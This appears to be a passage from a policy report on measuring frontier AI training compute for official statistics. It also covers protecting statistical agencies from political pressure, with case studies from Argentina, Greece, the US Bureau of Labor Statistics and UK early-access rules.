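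*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows a related gap in the Commission's list of exclusions. The list covers training a grading model but doesn't mention running one. During reinforcement learning, 32 extra chips ran a model that graded the answers. The developer counted these chips as a separate block, but another developer might leave them out.

In distillation, a company trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Epoch identifies three uses of compute: training the small model, training the large one, and running the large one to produce the outputs the small one learns from. Policies typically count only the first. The Commission explicitly excludes training the large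 model.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can cause double counting. The European Commission's figure for a model includes the compute used to produce any earlier weights (trained parameters) that went into it. Suppose a base model took 2.0 units to train, and a company made three variants for 0.1 each. The variants' official figures would be 2.1 each, or 6.3 together, but training all four models took only 2.3 units. Small modifications can also be missing from legal filings because, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

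A statistical body could avoid double counting, and much of the argument over distillation, by counting compute in the quarter it is used instead of adding up all the compute behind each finished model. It would still need a rule for rented hardware. If a developer trains a model on a cloud company's chips, both companies might report the run, or each might leave it to the other. The simplest rule is that whoever ordered the job reports it. That rule would have to cover contractors who generate training data for a developer, and it would exclude chips that the developer reserved but left idle.

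The largest gap may come from chip speed. The Forum accepts an estimate that multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed, which real training rarely approaches. *EngGPT2* (2026), another technical report on a language model, records about 235,000 chip-hours of pre-training. That would be 2.6 × 10²³ operations at peak speed, but the chips ran at 21% of peak, which gives 5.5 × 10²². In one later stage they ran at 8%, so a count at peak speed would be more than 12 times the actual number. The Commission's formula includes actual speed, but a company may not have measured it for every run. *Thomson* applies the speeds measured on its small model to its large one.

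### One company, two totals

In the earlier invented example, Company C, the largest developer, reported 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations for the quarter. The table shows how it could have arrived at that figure under the Commission's rules, and what it would have reported if the form had asked for all compute used to develop models. All quantities are invented and are in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| What the chips did | Commission's rules | All model development |
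|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained a model that C released | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned that model | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Generated private synthetic data for it, most of which C discarded | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trained a larger, unreleased model for it to imitate | – | 2.2 |
| Ran a training job that C abandoned | – | 0.9 |
| Ran exploratory experiments | – | 0.8 |
| Trained grading models | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **3.1** | **7.2** |

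A company could honestly report either total. The first covers what went into a product, and the second covers what the company did. If C also based its count on its chips' peak speed, when they averaged 40% of it, the second total would be 18.0.

If C switched from the first definition to the second and the other four developers changed nothing, the industry total would rise 51%, from 8.0 to 12.1. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier systems' training compute at about six months. An industry total growing at that pace would rise 41% a quarter, so one company's change of definition could be mistaken for a quarter's growth.

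Companies might choose definitions that produce the figures they want. A developer close to a legal threshold would want a low figure, while one seeking investors might want a high one. Because the Commission allows a 30% error margin, a model reported at 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold.

A developer can also stay below the threshold by changing how it builds or runs its models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when it answers questions. All four are legitimate, and none of the legal regimes the paper compares imposes duties based on the compute used to answer questions.

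Regulators could not easily catch a false figure either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all three jurisdictions it examines rely on what companies report, with no independent technical check. A statistical form could make gaming harder by giving every activity in the table its own line. A company could still put an abandoned run under experiments, but the sum of the lines would not change, and staff could compare that sum with the company's total chip time.

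### Information beyond compute

Compute totals don't show what AI systems are allowed to do inside a company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out questions on the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of models that developers use internally. Some of the answers would be easy to combine across companies. For example, developers would state whether AI systems usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changed significantly.

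Even "internal deployment" needs a definition. Earlier work applied the term only to AI systems available solely inside the company. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does sensitive work there, such as research or generating training data. Under the narrower definition, a model would drop out of the count once it was released publicly, even if the company's engineers kept using it.

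IFP proposes five categories of information:

1. General AI capabilities and the science of AI, such as how much improvement extra compute buys.
2. AI's ability to do the tasks involved in AI R&D.
3. What each company is doing to automate its R&D.
4. How companies manage the risks of automation, and what incidents occur.
5. The documents that describe how a company intends its models to behave.

The third category adds the most to Chan and colleagues' list. IFP would compare the compute used on AI-designed experiments with the compute used on human-designed ones. This measure is closely relevant to the legislator's question because it covers deciding what to try as well as writing the code. IFP also asks how far internal models outperform public ones, and how much of a company's progress comes from each cause, such as better data or better algorithms.

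Only some of this suits a statistical body. It could add up the compute used for AI-designed experiments, but it could not average five documents about how models should behave. Attributing progress to causes would also be hard to standardise, because it would depend heavily on each company's own analysis.

### Is the commercial sensitivity manageable?

IFP argues that most of this information should be public and that concerns about its commercial and geopolitical sensitivity are "manageable". It says that most or all frontier developers in the United States and China probably already know the industry-level technical facts, so publishing them would change little. It also says that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the commercial harm. IFP makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and accepts that some especially sensitive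 information should go only to the US government.

The first reason is plausible for general findings, such as how performance improves with more compute. It is weaker for how a company currently divides its compute, which rivals have to guess. The second reason is that disclosure is worth some commercial harm. A company's lawyers may disagree, and IFP doesn't propose to compel disclosure, because it would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. Its approach therefore depends on companies volunteering facts that many have recently stopped publishing.

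Charnock and colleagues argue for restricted sharing. They worry that if one developer publicly revealed a large shift of compute towards internal AI research, its competitors might speed up their own research. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. But readers of the summaries would have to trust whoever saw the details.

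An industry total falls between the two positions. It would show the public the trend without ranking the companies. It might still encourage a race if it showed internal use rising across the industry, though no developer could tell from it which rival it needed to catch. Timing also matters. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could share the expected dates and compute of a frontier training run before it starts, either publicly or with trusted partners. Rivals could learn much more from those plans than from last quarter's total.

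IFP's claim seems right for shares and totals that cover several companies and are published after the fact. For one company's current or planned use of compute, the case for restricted sharing is stronger. Either way, companies would first need common measures. Sarma and colleagues want developers to build standard internal monitoring now, in formats they could share later, but warn that individual companies may be reluctant to go first.

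### Keeping the figures comparable over time

A standard agreed this year may not suit next year's technology. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compared the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines with a working paper from earlier that year and found that the Commission's position had changed on several points. Orrick expects more changes as the technology develops, and the Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines. A regulator mainly needs the current rule, but a statistical body has to compare this quarter's figures with earlier ones measured under the old rule.

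Detailed forms also help when a definition changes. If Company C's returns list abandoned runs separately, staff can add them to past totals. For activities that nobody recorded, the body could use an established technique from price statistics and measure one quarter under both definitions. Suppose that quarter's total is 10.0 under the old definition and 12.5 under the new one, and the next quarter's total is 15.0 under the new one. Compute grew by 20%, from 12.5 to 15.0, but a reader who compared 15.0 with 10.0 would think it had grown by 50%. Companies would have to fill in two forms for the overlapping quarter, so the body would do better to save up changes and make them once a year.

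The group of respondents will also change. If the body surveyed every company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, more companies would qualify as chips improved, and the total would jump each time one joined. The body could publish the full total alongside growth for only the companies that reported in both of the quarters being compared.

Linking can't fix a measure whose meaning changes over time. As better algorithms get more out of the same compute, a flat compute total hides more and more progress. Chan and colleagues' fifth metric, the compute needed to reach a fixed test score, would show this progress. But AI systems soon reach the top scores on most tests, so the body would have to keep adding harder tests and run the old and new ones on the same models.

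The share of research that AI does has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all the tasks while one that still needs people, such as setting the direction of research, limits progress. A rise from 95% to 100% might then speed up progress far more than a rise from 20% to 60%. To give readers some warning, the body could publish a list of the kinds of research task that people still do at every developer.

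## Does legal independence protect statistics from political pressure?

Company C could honestly report 3.1 or 7.2 for the same quarter, depending on the definition, so whoever chooses the definitions has considerable control over the industry total. A government might want a low figure if it had promised to restrain AI, or a high one if it was seeking money for a race with another country. Under the UN's principles, governments should leave such choices to professional statisticians, but only national law can require it.

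### What a law can protect

A law can block some of the ways a minister might interfere with statistics and leave others open. Suppose a minister wants a compute total of 8.0 to be smaller. She could tell staff to leave out abandoned runs, or to hold the figure back until after an election. If the head of the body refused, she could dismiss him, or appoint someone more obliging when his term ended. She could also leave the figure alone and cut the budget until the body stopped publishing it, or push out the experienced staff. A separate overseer could at least tell the public what she had done.

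The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, has unusually clear legal protection for what it publishes. Under its 1977 founding law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration*, the administrator can collect and analyse data without approval from anyone else in the department, and no other federal official has to approve the substance of a statistical report before publication. The President appoints the administrator with the Senate's consent and must choose someone with suitable professional experience, but the law sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. It also requires an annual audit under a section of another law, but Congress repealed that section in 1995, so the requirement now has little practical effect.

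A newer American rule, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), covers 16 statistical agencies and units, including the EIA. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it under a 2018 law. Each agency decides its own methods, what it publishes and when, and it must announce the dates of its regular releases before the year begins. Its parent department must let it publish without clearance, and the department's staff may not comment on a figure before its release.

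The rule also covers funding, which the EIA's law does not. Departments must let their statistical agencies take part in budget talks with OMB. If a department and its agency both conclude that the budget request is too small, the department must explain in writing what would suffer. The department can avoid this by disagreeing that the request is too small, but the agency can still send its own account to the chief statistician, the OMB official who coordinates the statistical system.

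Each department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must review compliance, starting no earlier than 10 December 2026 and then at least every three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025), the chief statistician must raise any deficiencies with the agency and its department. OMB provided for remedial action against a statistical agency that persistently fails to comply, but its review procedure includes no equivalent penalty for the parent department. Because OMB answers to the President, its rule could hardly limit his power to dismiss an agency's head.

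The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 put a board, now called the UK Statistics Authority, between British ministers and statisticians. The board reports to Parliament and oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS). It also runs the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks official statistics against the code of practice. The regulator is therefore separate from ministers, but not fully separate from the ONS, the largest producer it regulates.

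Regulation 223/2009 is the EU's basic law on statistics. A 2015 amendment gave the head of each national office sole responsibility for the methods, content and timing of the European statistics the office produces, and barred heads from taking instructions from governments. A 2024 amendment kept this approach and dealt mostly with new sources, such as private companies' data.

| What the minister might attack | EIA law | US rule of 2024 | UK Act | EU regulation |
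|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of head | President appoints, Senate consents | Not covered | Crown appoints on ministers' advice | Professional criteria only |
| Dismissal | No limits | No limits | Terms of appointment apply | Reasons must not compromise professional independence |
| Fixed term | None | None | Recent chairs had five years | National law decides |
| Methods | Department has no veto | Agency decides | Statisticians decide, except for some changes to one price index | Head alone decides |
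| Release | No outside approval of content | Agency decides content and dates | Code of practice applies, but ministers set the rules on early access | Head alone decides |
| Budget | No guarantee | Agency joins the talks | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Staff | No special protection | Agency judges candidates on expertise | Authority employs its own staff | Head manages the office |
| Separate overseer | Audit clause has lapsed | Department's inspector general | Regulator under the same board | European advisory board; national bodies optional |

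All four texts protect methods and releases better than they protect the head's job, and none guarantees funding. Only the EU regulation limits the reasons for dismissing the head, and even then a government could cite a permitted reason when its real motive is political.

### Argentina's price index

Argentina's statistical institute, INDEC, was part of the Ministry of Economy, and the government could choose and dismiss its leaders, but INDEC's 1968 law protected respondents' confidentiality. In 2006 the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, began pressing Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, for the names of the shops where INDEC collected prices. She refused because the law made them confidential. In January 2007 the government replaced her.

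The government had a financial as well as a political reason to want low inflation figures. Many of its bonds paid holders according to the index, so each point of inflation the official figures left out saved the government money.

Outsiders could measure the damage because anyone can look up a price. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo built an index from prices on the website of a large Argentine supermarket. Between October 2007 and March 2011 it showed inflation of about 20% a year, while the official rate averaged about 8%. Over those 41 months, prices would rise by about 86% at the first rate and 30% at the second. The same method came close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, which suggests that the gap in Argentina wasn't due to online prices rising faster than prices in shops.

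In 2011 Argentina's government began fining private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates under their own names. They reported inflation of 25.6% for 2012, compared with the official 10.8%. A later experiment on Argentines' inflation beliefs confirmed that they had learned to discount the official rate by then.

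The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires its members to supply accurate economic data, censured Argentina in February 2013. It had never before censured a member over the quality of its data. The censure carried no fine, but it made the dispute official, and Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014. INDEC thoroughly repaired the index only after an election, when a new government took office in December 2015. It stopped publishing the index for some months during the rebuilding and resumed in June 2016. The IMF lifted the censure that November, almost ten years after Bevacqua's removal. INDEC now warns readers to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with caution.

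The confidentiality law gave Bevacqua a reason to refuse, but it did not protect her job, and INDEC had no independent overseer she could appeal to. Outside data limited how many people believed the false figures, but Argentina still lacked the accurate official figure it needed for its bonds, pensions and wage negotiations.

A false total for AI computing capacity would be harder to detect than Argentina's false inflation rate, which was less than half the independent estimate and could be checked against supermarket prices. Epoch AI's estimate of the five developers' total capacity probably has a margin of error of more than 18% in either direction. Outsiders could therefore expose a large and lasting distortion of the AI data, but probably not one of 10%.

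### Greece's deficit

Greece's official deficit figure had been false before the government gave its statisticians independence. In early 2009 the government expected a budget deficit of 3.7% of national income for the year. After an October election, the new government raised the estimate to about 12.5%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had questioned Greek data for years, and a European Commission report in January 2010 described political interference in them. That March, Greece passed a law making its statistical office an independent authority, ELSTAT. In April, the reported deficit for 2009 was 13.6%.

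Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF, took charge of ELSTAT in August 2010. In November he sent Eurostat a corrected deficit of 15.4%. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservations and continued to defend it.

Georgiou's critics, including members of ELSTAT's board, accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsh spending cuts. The dates count against this, because Greece had agreed to its first international rescue loan and the accompanying spending cuts in May 2010, three months before he arrived. The deficit estimate had also already risen by 9.9 of the 11.7 points that separated the first estimate from his.

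Prosecutors charged him anyway in 2013. Greek courts rejected the main accusation, that he had inflated the deficit, more than once, but the case was repeatedly revived and ended only in 2019. A court acquitted him of a lesser charge, breach of duty, in 2016, but an appeals court convicted him in August 2017 for sending the figure to Eurostat without putting it to a vote of ELSTAT's board. He received a two-year suspended sentence, and Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018. A former official at the statistical office also won a civil case against him over a statement in which he defended the revised figures.

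Georgiou's conviction conflicted with the European code of practice for statistics. The code already gave the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases, which is incompatible with having to win a vote on a deficit figure. But the code was not binding in 2010, and the rule became binding only with an EU amendment in 2015. In *Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had denied him a fair trial because its supreme court had not explained why it declined to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the European rules. The judgment did not itself cancel the conviction.

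Greece therefore had a legally independent statistics agency, and the corrected deficit figure stood, largely because Eurostat had the authority to accept or reject it. Georgiou had much less protection. Eurostat could vouch for his figures but could not stop a Greek prosecutor from charging him, and the European court ruled more than twelve years after the decision that got him convicted. His successors could reasonably conclude that publishing an accurate figure might lead to a decade in court.

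An AI data body could reduce this danger by stating in its charter who approves each figure, and by agreeing to pay the legal costs of staff who follow its published methods. ELSTAT's trouble began when its board thought it should vote on a figure. An AI data body with company or government representatives on its board could face the same dispute.

### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

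The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the monthly American jobs figures. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000. President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

Axios' *Amid Trump orders to fire BLS commissioner, here's why jobs data revisions* (2025) quotes Trump's post, which called the revision a "major mistake" and said such numbers "can't be manipulated for political purposes". Error and manipulation are different accusations. Revisions alone don't show whether an agency is honest, because an honest agency can make a large mistake and a dishonest one can avoid revisions by never correcting anything. Trump gave no evidence of manipulation, and economists of both parties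 and former commissioners disputed the claim.

Axios calls the revision the second-largest over two months, after that of May 2020, when the pandemic had just hit. But the American workforce has grown a great deal, so the same proportional error now involves more jobs. Econbrowser's *What other BLS commissioners should've been fired but weren't* (2025) uses a Goldman Sachs series that adjusts for this. By that measure, a President who dismissed commissioners over revisions of this size would also have dismissed six of McEntarfer's predecessors, from one who took office in 1946 to William Beach, who served under Trump.

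Critics of the bureau's accuracy had better evidence a month later. The BLS announced that it had overestimated job growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, according to WRTV's *BLS revises job numbers after overcounting 911,000 positions*. That is about 76,000 a month, more than the gain first reported for July. The early figures come from a survey of employers, and the BLS later checks them against much fuller records. The correction shows that the survey estimates were too high, but not that anyone had meddled with them, and most of that year fell under the previous President.

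On paper, the commissioner has more protection than the head of the EIA, because the BLS's own law sets a four-year term. But the law includes the words "unless sooner removed" and sets no grounds for removal. McEntarfer had served about a year and a half when she was dismissed. OMB's rule had been in force for less than eight months, and it protected the bureau's methods and release dates but not her job. Congress could try to require a reason for dismissal, though how far it can restrict a President in this way is constitutionally disputed.

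The law did more to constrain the choice of a successor. The Senate had to confirm Trump's first choice, E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau. Smith reports in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that the White House withdrew Antoni after deciding he lacked the votes. William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for a year in the meantime.

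Brett Matsumoto, a specialist in measuring inflation, had worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) since 2015. Trump formally nominated him as commissioner on 11 May 2026, and he took office on 11 August, according to the bureau's *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026). The Senate approved him on 7 August by 51 to 47, but the vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so we can infer little about him from the narrow margin. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, said he worried her much less than the first nominee had (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026).

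Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change in data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. So far the published figures fit that promise. On 4 December 2026 the BLS reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, the bureau had published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

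An agency under orders to please the President is unlikely to have published these numbers. But we can't tell from them whether staff now hesitate over smaller choices, such as which of two defensible methods to adopt, when one would produce a worse headline. The staff are probably the best safeguard against outright falsification. The commissioner is the only political appointee among about 2,000 people, so anyone who wanted to falsify a figure would need many career employees to stay silent. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, expects that whistleblowers would expose any meddling. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, she said that political attacks and withheld resources might do more lasting damage.

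### Independence in law and in practice

The bureau's resources had already shrunk. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 it reduced the sample of prices behind its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown then prevented it from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, and for the first time in its history it did not publish the monthly rate. These losses took more figures away from the public than the dismissal did. But they don't prove a plan to suppress statistics, since the BLS had lacked money under both parties and the shutdown also stopped much other government work.

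The gap between legal protection and practice is widest at the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). In 2024 the American Statistical Association judged the EIA's legal autonomy the strongest of the 13 principal US statistical agencies. The association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) estimated that the EIA had lost 35% of its staff since the 2024 fiscal year and rated its resources "weak". The EIA's budget had stayed at $135 million, so protecting the budget alone would not have kept the staff.

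The EIA also dropped its annual report on shipments of solar panels, saying that the data were no longer worth the burden of collecting them. The government of the day favoured fossil fuels, so a reader might suspect a political motive, but a shortage of staff would lead to the same decision, and an outsider can't easily tell which was the reason. When a body drops a series, it could publish the cost of producing it and the names of the people who made the decision, so that suspicious readers have something to check.

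None of this broke the founding law. In March 2026, when the EIA (2026) announced a voluntary survey of energy use at data centres, it still correctly stated that its data need no approval from any other federal official. But this independence did not help a team that had lost a third of its members.

Several former heads of American agencies think that custom protects statistics more than law does. In a discussion in *Establishing and Maintaining Trust in a Federal Statistical Agency* (Groves and Pierson, 2022), Hermann Habermann recalls learning, as deputy director of the Census Bureau, that his superiors had decided to postpone a poverty report until after an election. He told them that they had the authority to do it but that he would resign in protest, and the release date did not change.

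Another participant, James Lynch, once ran the Bureau of Justice Statistics. An earlier director, Larry Greenfeld, had lost his job after resisting Justice Department officials who wanted to reword a press release. The release concerned a survey in which Black Americans were no more likely than others to be stopped by police, but more likely to face force once stopped. After the dismissal, the National Academies added to their guide that agency heads should be able to issue press releases without clearance. Lynch later used this passage to refuse a press office that wanted control of his releases, so Greenfeld's dismissal strengthened the custom he had defended.

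Lynch concludes that statistical agencies depend on people who are willing to resign noisily, and that new laws may not help. His argument is strongest where a scandal would damage the government. In Argentina, Bevacqua's removal caused a scandal, but false figures continued for nearly nine years. Threats to resign also lose their force when the government wants the person gone. And written rules helped even Lynch, since the press office backed down when he could point to a rule and to OMB's support for it.

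Job security matters because staff need time to learn the customs. The Trump administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. Groshen fears that the category will include statisticians, who don't make policy but whose numbers affect it. That would make it easier to dismiss the few people who would object to a false figure.

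The overseers' independence is also in doubt. In January 2026 Stuart Levenbach, an OMB official whom Trump had nominated to run a consumer finance regulator, became chief statistician, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump's CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026). Daily Research News' *U.S. Chief Statistician Role Changes Hands Again* (2026) reports that his predecessor held the post for six months. Neither fact shows that anyone interfered with a statistic, but OMB's rule relies on the chief statistician to press departments that fail to comply, and a White House official with the prospect of another job is poorly placed to press the White House's allies. The administration had also disbanded outside advisory boards that could have examined the BLS's revisions in public.

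### Independence and democratic accountability

Statisticians do not answer to voters as an elected government does, yet their figures affect pensions, wages and taxes. People can fairly ask why statisticians should be independent of that government. A President is also entitled to ask whether an agency that was wrong by 911,000 jobs is doing its work well.

Habermann replies that American agencies should remain subject to Congress, which authorises, funds and oversees them. They need professional independence, so that politicians can decide whether unemployment is measured without influencing the result. This matters to voters because they use the figures to judge the government. In 2011, Argentines who wanted to vote on their government's inflation record had to get the number from an opposition politician.

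Governments can also benefit from the independence of statistical agencies. Charles Rothwell, who directed the National Center for Health Statistics, once received a call from the White House about a forthcoming report on health insurance, just as the Obama administration's insurance reform was taking effect. He explained that a good result would help the White House less if people thought it had been involved in the release, and the White House agreed to stay out of it.

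Politicians can properly oversee a statistical agency's competence, but they should investigate before dismissing its head. If the White House had asked outside statisticians to examine the BLS's survey and publish their findings, it might have learned why the early estimates were too high. It could not learn that by dismissing McEntarfer, whose replacement inherited the same survey.

Letting politicians choose the subjects and statisticians choose the methods still leaves two difficulties. One is that politicians can avoid an unwelcome number by making sure nobody collects it. When researchers asked Lynch to add questions on gun ownership to a national crime survey, he decided against it, partly because he thought a hostile Congress might then end the survey. The public got no figures, although he had kept his professional independence. A legislature could likewise leave a compute body's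 methods alone but forbid it to ask about the automation of AI research.

The other difficulty is that a choice of method can transfer money from one group to another. Britain's Retail Prices Index uses a formula that tends to overstate inflation. Some government bonds pay according to the index, so correcting it helps taxpayers and hurts bondholders. Under the 2007 Act, the Statistics Authority must consult the Bank of England before changing the index. If the Bank finds that a change is fundamental and would seriously harm holders of certain bonds, the Authority also needs the consent of the Chancellor, the finance minister. In 2019 the Authority proposed aligning the index with a better one, but in 2020 the Chancellor refused to consent to this before 2030, when the last of those bonds matures.

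This is political control over a method, but it is narrow and public in three ways that Moreno's control over Argentina's index was not. Parliament wrote the exception into law, the Chancellor had to take responsibility for the refusal, and the statisticians could still say publicly that the index was poor.

Money and legal duties could come to depend on AI data in the same way. Suppose a law required extra safety tests for any developer responsible for more than a tenth of the industry's training compute. The body's decision on whether to count abandoned training runs could then determine whether a company had to undergo the tests, so companies and ministers would both have a reason to lobby the statisticians. Legislators could avoid much of this by defining in the law itself what counts as training compute for the safety tests. The body could then improve its published measure without changing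 anyone's legal duties.

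## Which methods, reviews and release rules make figures credible?

Readers may suspect statisticians of favouring someone even if no minister or company can overrule them. Suppose the invented compute total falls from 8.0 to 7.4 just before an election in which AI safety is an issue. A critic might say that staff picked a method to get that result, chose a convenient time to release it, or let friends trade on it before publication. Statistical offices have practices that answer each charge, mostly by giving critics something they can check.

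### Published methods and error estimates

The body can answer the charge that a figure is arbitrary by publishing its method. If it publishes its definitions and its rules for correcting returns before the quarter begins, nobody can say that staff chose a rule because they liked the result. A critic may still object to counting abandoned runs, but she can see that the body also counted them last quarter, when they raised the total.

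An error estimate shows which changes are too small to interpret. During the Nixon administration, American unemployment seemed to be falling, but the change was not statistically significant, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not report a decrease. In the discussion that Groves and Pierson published, Charles Rothwell recalls that this displeased the President and that the two officials responsible, Harold Goldstein and Peter Henle, later left the bureau. Anyone who knew the survey's margin of error could have confirmed that they had followed an ordinary statistical rule.

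Statisticians can calculate much of a household survey's margin of error from its sample size, but a compute total involves no sampling if all five developers reply. Its errors would come from faulty logs, estimated chip speeds and disputed categories, so the body would have to measure them, perhaps by auditing a few returns each quarter. If the audits showed that a typical return was off by 5%, and the companies' errors were unrelated, the total would typically be off by about 0.2 and the change between two quarters by about 0.3. A fall of 0.6, twice that, would probably be real. Staff need not worry much about publishing a margin of error, since experiments have found that a numerical range reduces trust in a figure only slightly.

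### Fixed release dates

Announcing release dates well in advance answers the charge that someone timed a release to their advantage. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) announces the time as well as the day. For example, it said it would publish *Labour market transformation* (2026), a progress report on its surveys, at 9:30am on 15 April. Publishing it a week earlier to give a minister good news would have broken that public commitment.

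The rule also covers figures released early. The Home Office made an unscheduled release of an internal figure that resembled a forthcoming statistic on asylum seekers in hotels. It reported itself, and the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) agreed that it had breached the code of practice.

Delays are harder to judge. According to the American Statistical Association, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) postponed a monthly report on solar panel shipments from March 2025 to May, then to July, and then removed it from the schedule. Outsiders couldn't tell whether politics had played a part, as with the annual solar report that the EIA dropped. A body that expects to miss a date can at least publish the reason and a new date before the old one passes.

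A body covering AI would also be tempted to publish extra figures whenever something dramatic happened. It could adopt a standing rule for unscheduled releases, such as requiring three days' public notice.

### Revisions and corrections

A revision policy helps an office rebut the charge that its staff quietly change old numbers. The policy usually separates planned revisions, which use data that arrived late, from corrections of mistakes. In both cases the office publishes the old figure beside the new one and explains the change. It also warns readers in advance that figures may change. FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026) reports that ONS called its count of employees on payrolls in October provisional and likely to change. A politician may still allege wrongdoing, as happened when the American labour statistics commissioner was dismissed over a revision, but a published policy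 helps others to rebut the allegation.

Keeping every first estimate lets outsiders look for a pattern in the revisions. Suppose the body's first four totals were 8.0, 9.4, 11.0 and 12.6, later revised to 8.4, 9.9, 11.5 and 13.2. All four rose by about 5%. If the errors were random, some revisions would probably be downward, so the first estimates may be leaving something out, perhaps because one company always files part of its return late. Staff could then allow for the missing part in the next first estimate.

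Because so few companies would report, the body would have to publish corrections in batches. If it revised a total to correct only one company's figures, the change would reveal the size of that company's mistake.

### Figures without policy comment

When Rothwell joined America's National Center for Health Statistics, he planned to have the head of its parent department help release the data and add a statement. Henle, a relative, told him that this would help neither the department nor the agency. If a minister praises a figure in the document that announces it, readers may take it for the minister's figure, and the next government may distrust the people who produced it.

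Statisticians should publish first, in neutral language, and politicians should comment afterwards in separate documents. A body publishing compute data could write that the total fell by 7.5%, but not that the industry had shown restraint. It would also have to be as independent of its respondents as of politicians, because quoting a developer's chief executive would damage its credibility as much as quoting a minister.

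### Early access and the price of the pound

Equal access means that everyone gets a figure at the same time. Until 2017, many British ministers, advisers and officials had pre-release access, which let them see official figures 24 hours before the public. The rationale was that ministers needed a briefing before they commented.

The number of people with early access to GDP figures grew from 10 or 11 in 2006 to about 50 by 2015. When Andrew Dilnot became chair of the UK Statistics Authority, he reckoned that early figures reached unauthorised people about once every three months, according to Research Live's *Is a rethink needed on data access arrangements?*.

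A leak is hard to prove, but it may affect market prices before the figure is published. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, looked for this effect in the price of pound futures, contracts to exchange pounds for dollars at a later date. For each release they calculated the surprise, the published figure minus the median forecast of professional economists. If nobody knows the figure in advance, the pound should not move in the direction the surprise would push it until the release. They measured how far it had moved that way in the 90 minutes before.

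Four ONS releases reliably moved the pound between January 2012 and June 2017. For three of them (consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales), the pound began drifting about half an hour before the release, in the same direction as it moved afterwards. A surprise of one standard deviation in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22% in total, including about 0.10% before the release. On average, 42% of the total movement for the three figures came before the release. Two private business surveys also moved the pound, but officials had no early access to them, and the pound did not drift before they were published.

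ONS ended routine pre-release access on 1 July 2017. Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017) reports that the National Statistician, John Pullinger, said early access was undermining trust. From that July until the end of 2019, the pound drifted about 94% less before a release and moved about 32% more in the minutes after it.

These results strongly suggest leaks, although nobody traced one to a person. Traders who predicted the figures from satellite images or better models would have had no reason to stop in July 2017. Kurov and colleagues also checked that the Brexit referendum did not explain the drift. However, they had only about 30 releases of each figure after the change. A Reuters story in Business Recorder reports that the pound fell by more than half a cent in the minutes before a release in July 2017, and by almost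 as much again afterwards. This could have been a coincidence, or a leak from someone who still had access.

ONS still allows exceptions, but it publishes each one. Most have an obvious purpose. For example, the Bank of England has received inflation and employment figures early when it had to set interest rates shortly before their scheduled release.

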